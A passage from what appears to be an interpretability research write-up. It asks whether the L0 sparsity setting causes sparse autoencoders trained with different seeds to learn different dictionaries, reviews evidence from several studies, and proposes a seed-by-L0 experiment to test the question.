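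In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights. Latents could be harder to match between seeds with different starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs converge on the same latents with enough data, but the proof assumes that the best dictionary is unique, so it can't be evidence for uniqueness.

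### Whether the wrong L0 causes the disagreement

If L0 is too high, SAEs trained with different seeds could learn different dictionaries, because several dictionaries then reconstruct the input equally well and each seed gives different starting weights.

If L0 is too low, however, SAEs trained with different seeds could all learn the same wrong dictionary. The loss then favours mixtures that follow the correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed. Agreement between seeds alone therefore wouldn't show that L0 is correct.

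The "a" experiment of Peng and colleagues is the most direct evidence that sparsity contributes to disagreement between dictionaries, but it compares dictionaries of different widths rather than different seeds. They also suspect that the sparsity penalty in Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet was too strong, because latents for related San Francisco landmarks had similar directions. In their own Gemini SAEs, the median cosine between latents for two-letter beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072. The larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of width.

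Ghosh and colleagues keep the sparsity setting fixed within each comparison of data sizes, and Suvorikova and colleagues compare seeds mainly to find where they disagree. To test whether L0 causes the disagreement, researchers could train SAEs with several seeds at each of a range of L0 values, with the same width and enough data, and measure how many latents match in both direction and firing pattern. If agreement peaked near the L0 that does best on probing, the disagreement at other values would be weaker evidence against a definite set of features. If agreement stayed low at every L0, the case for a true L0 would be much weaker, although one L0 could still work best for a particular SAE.
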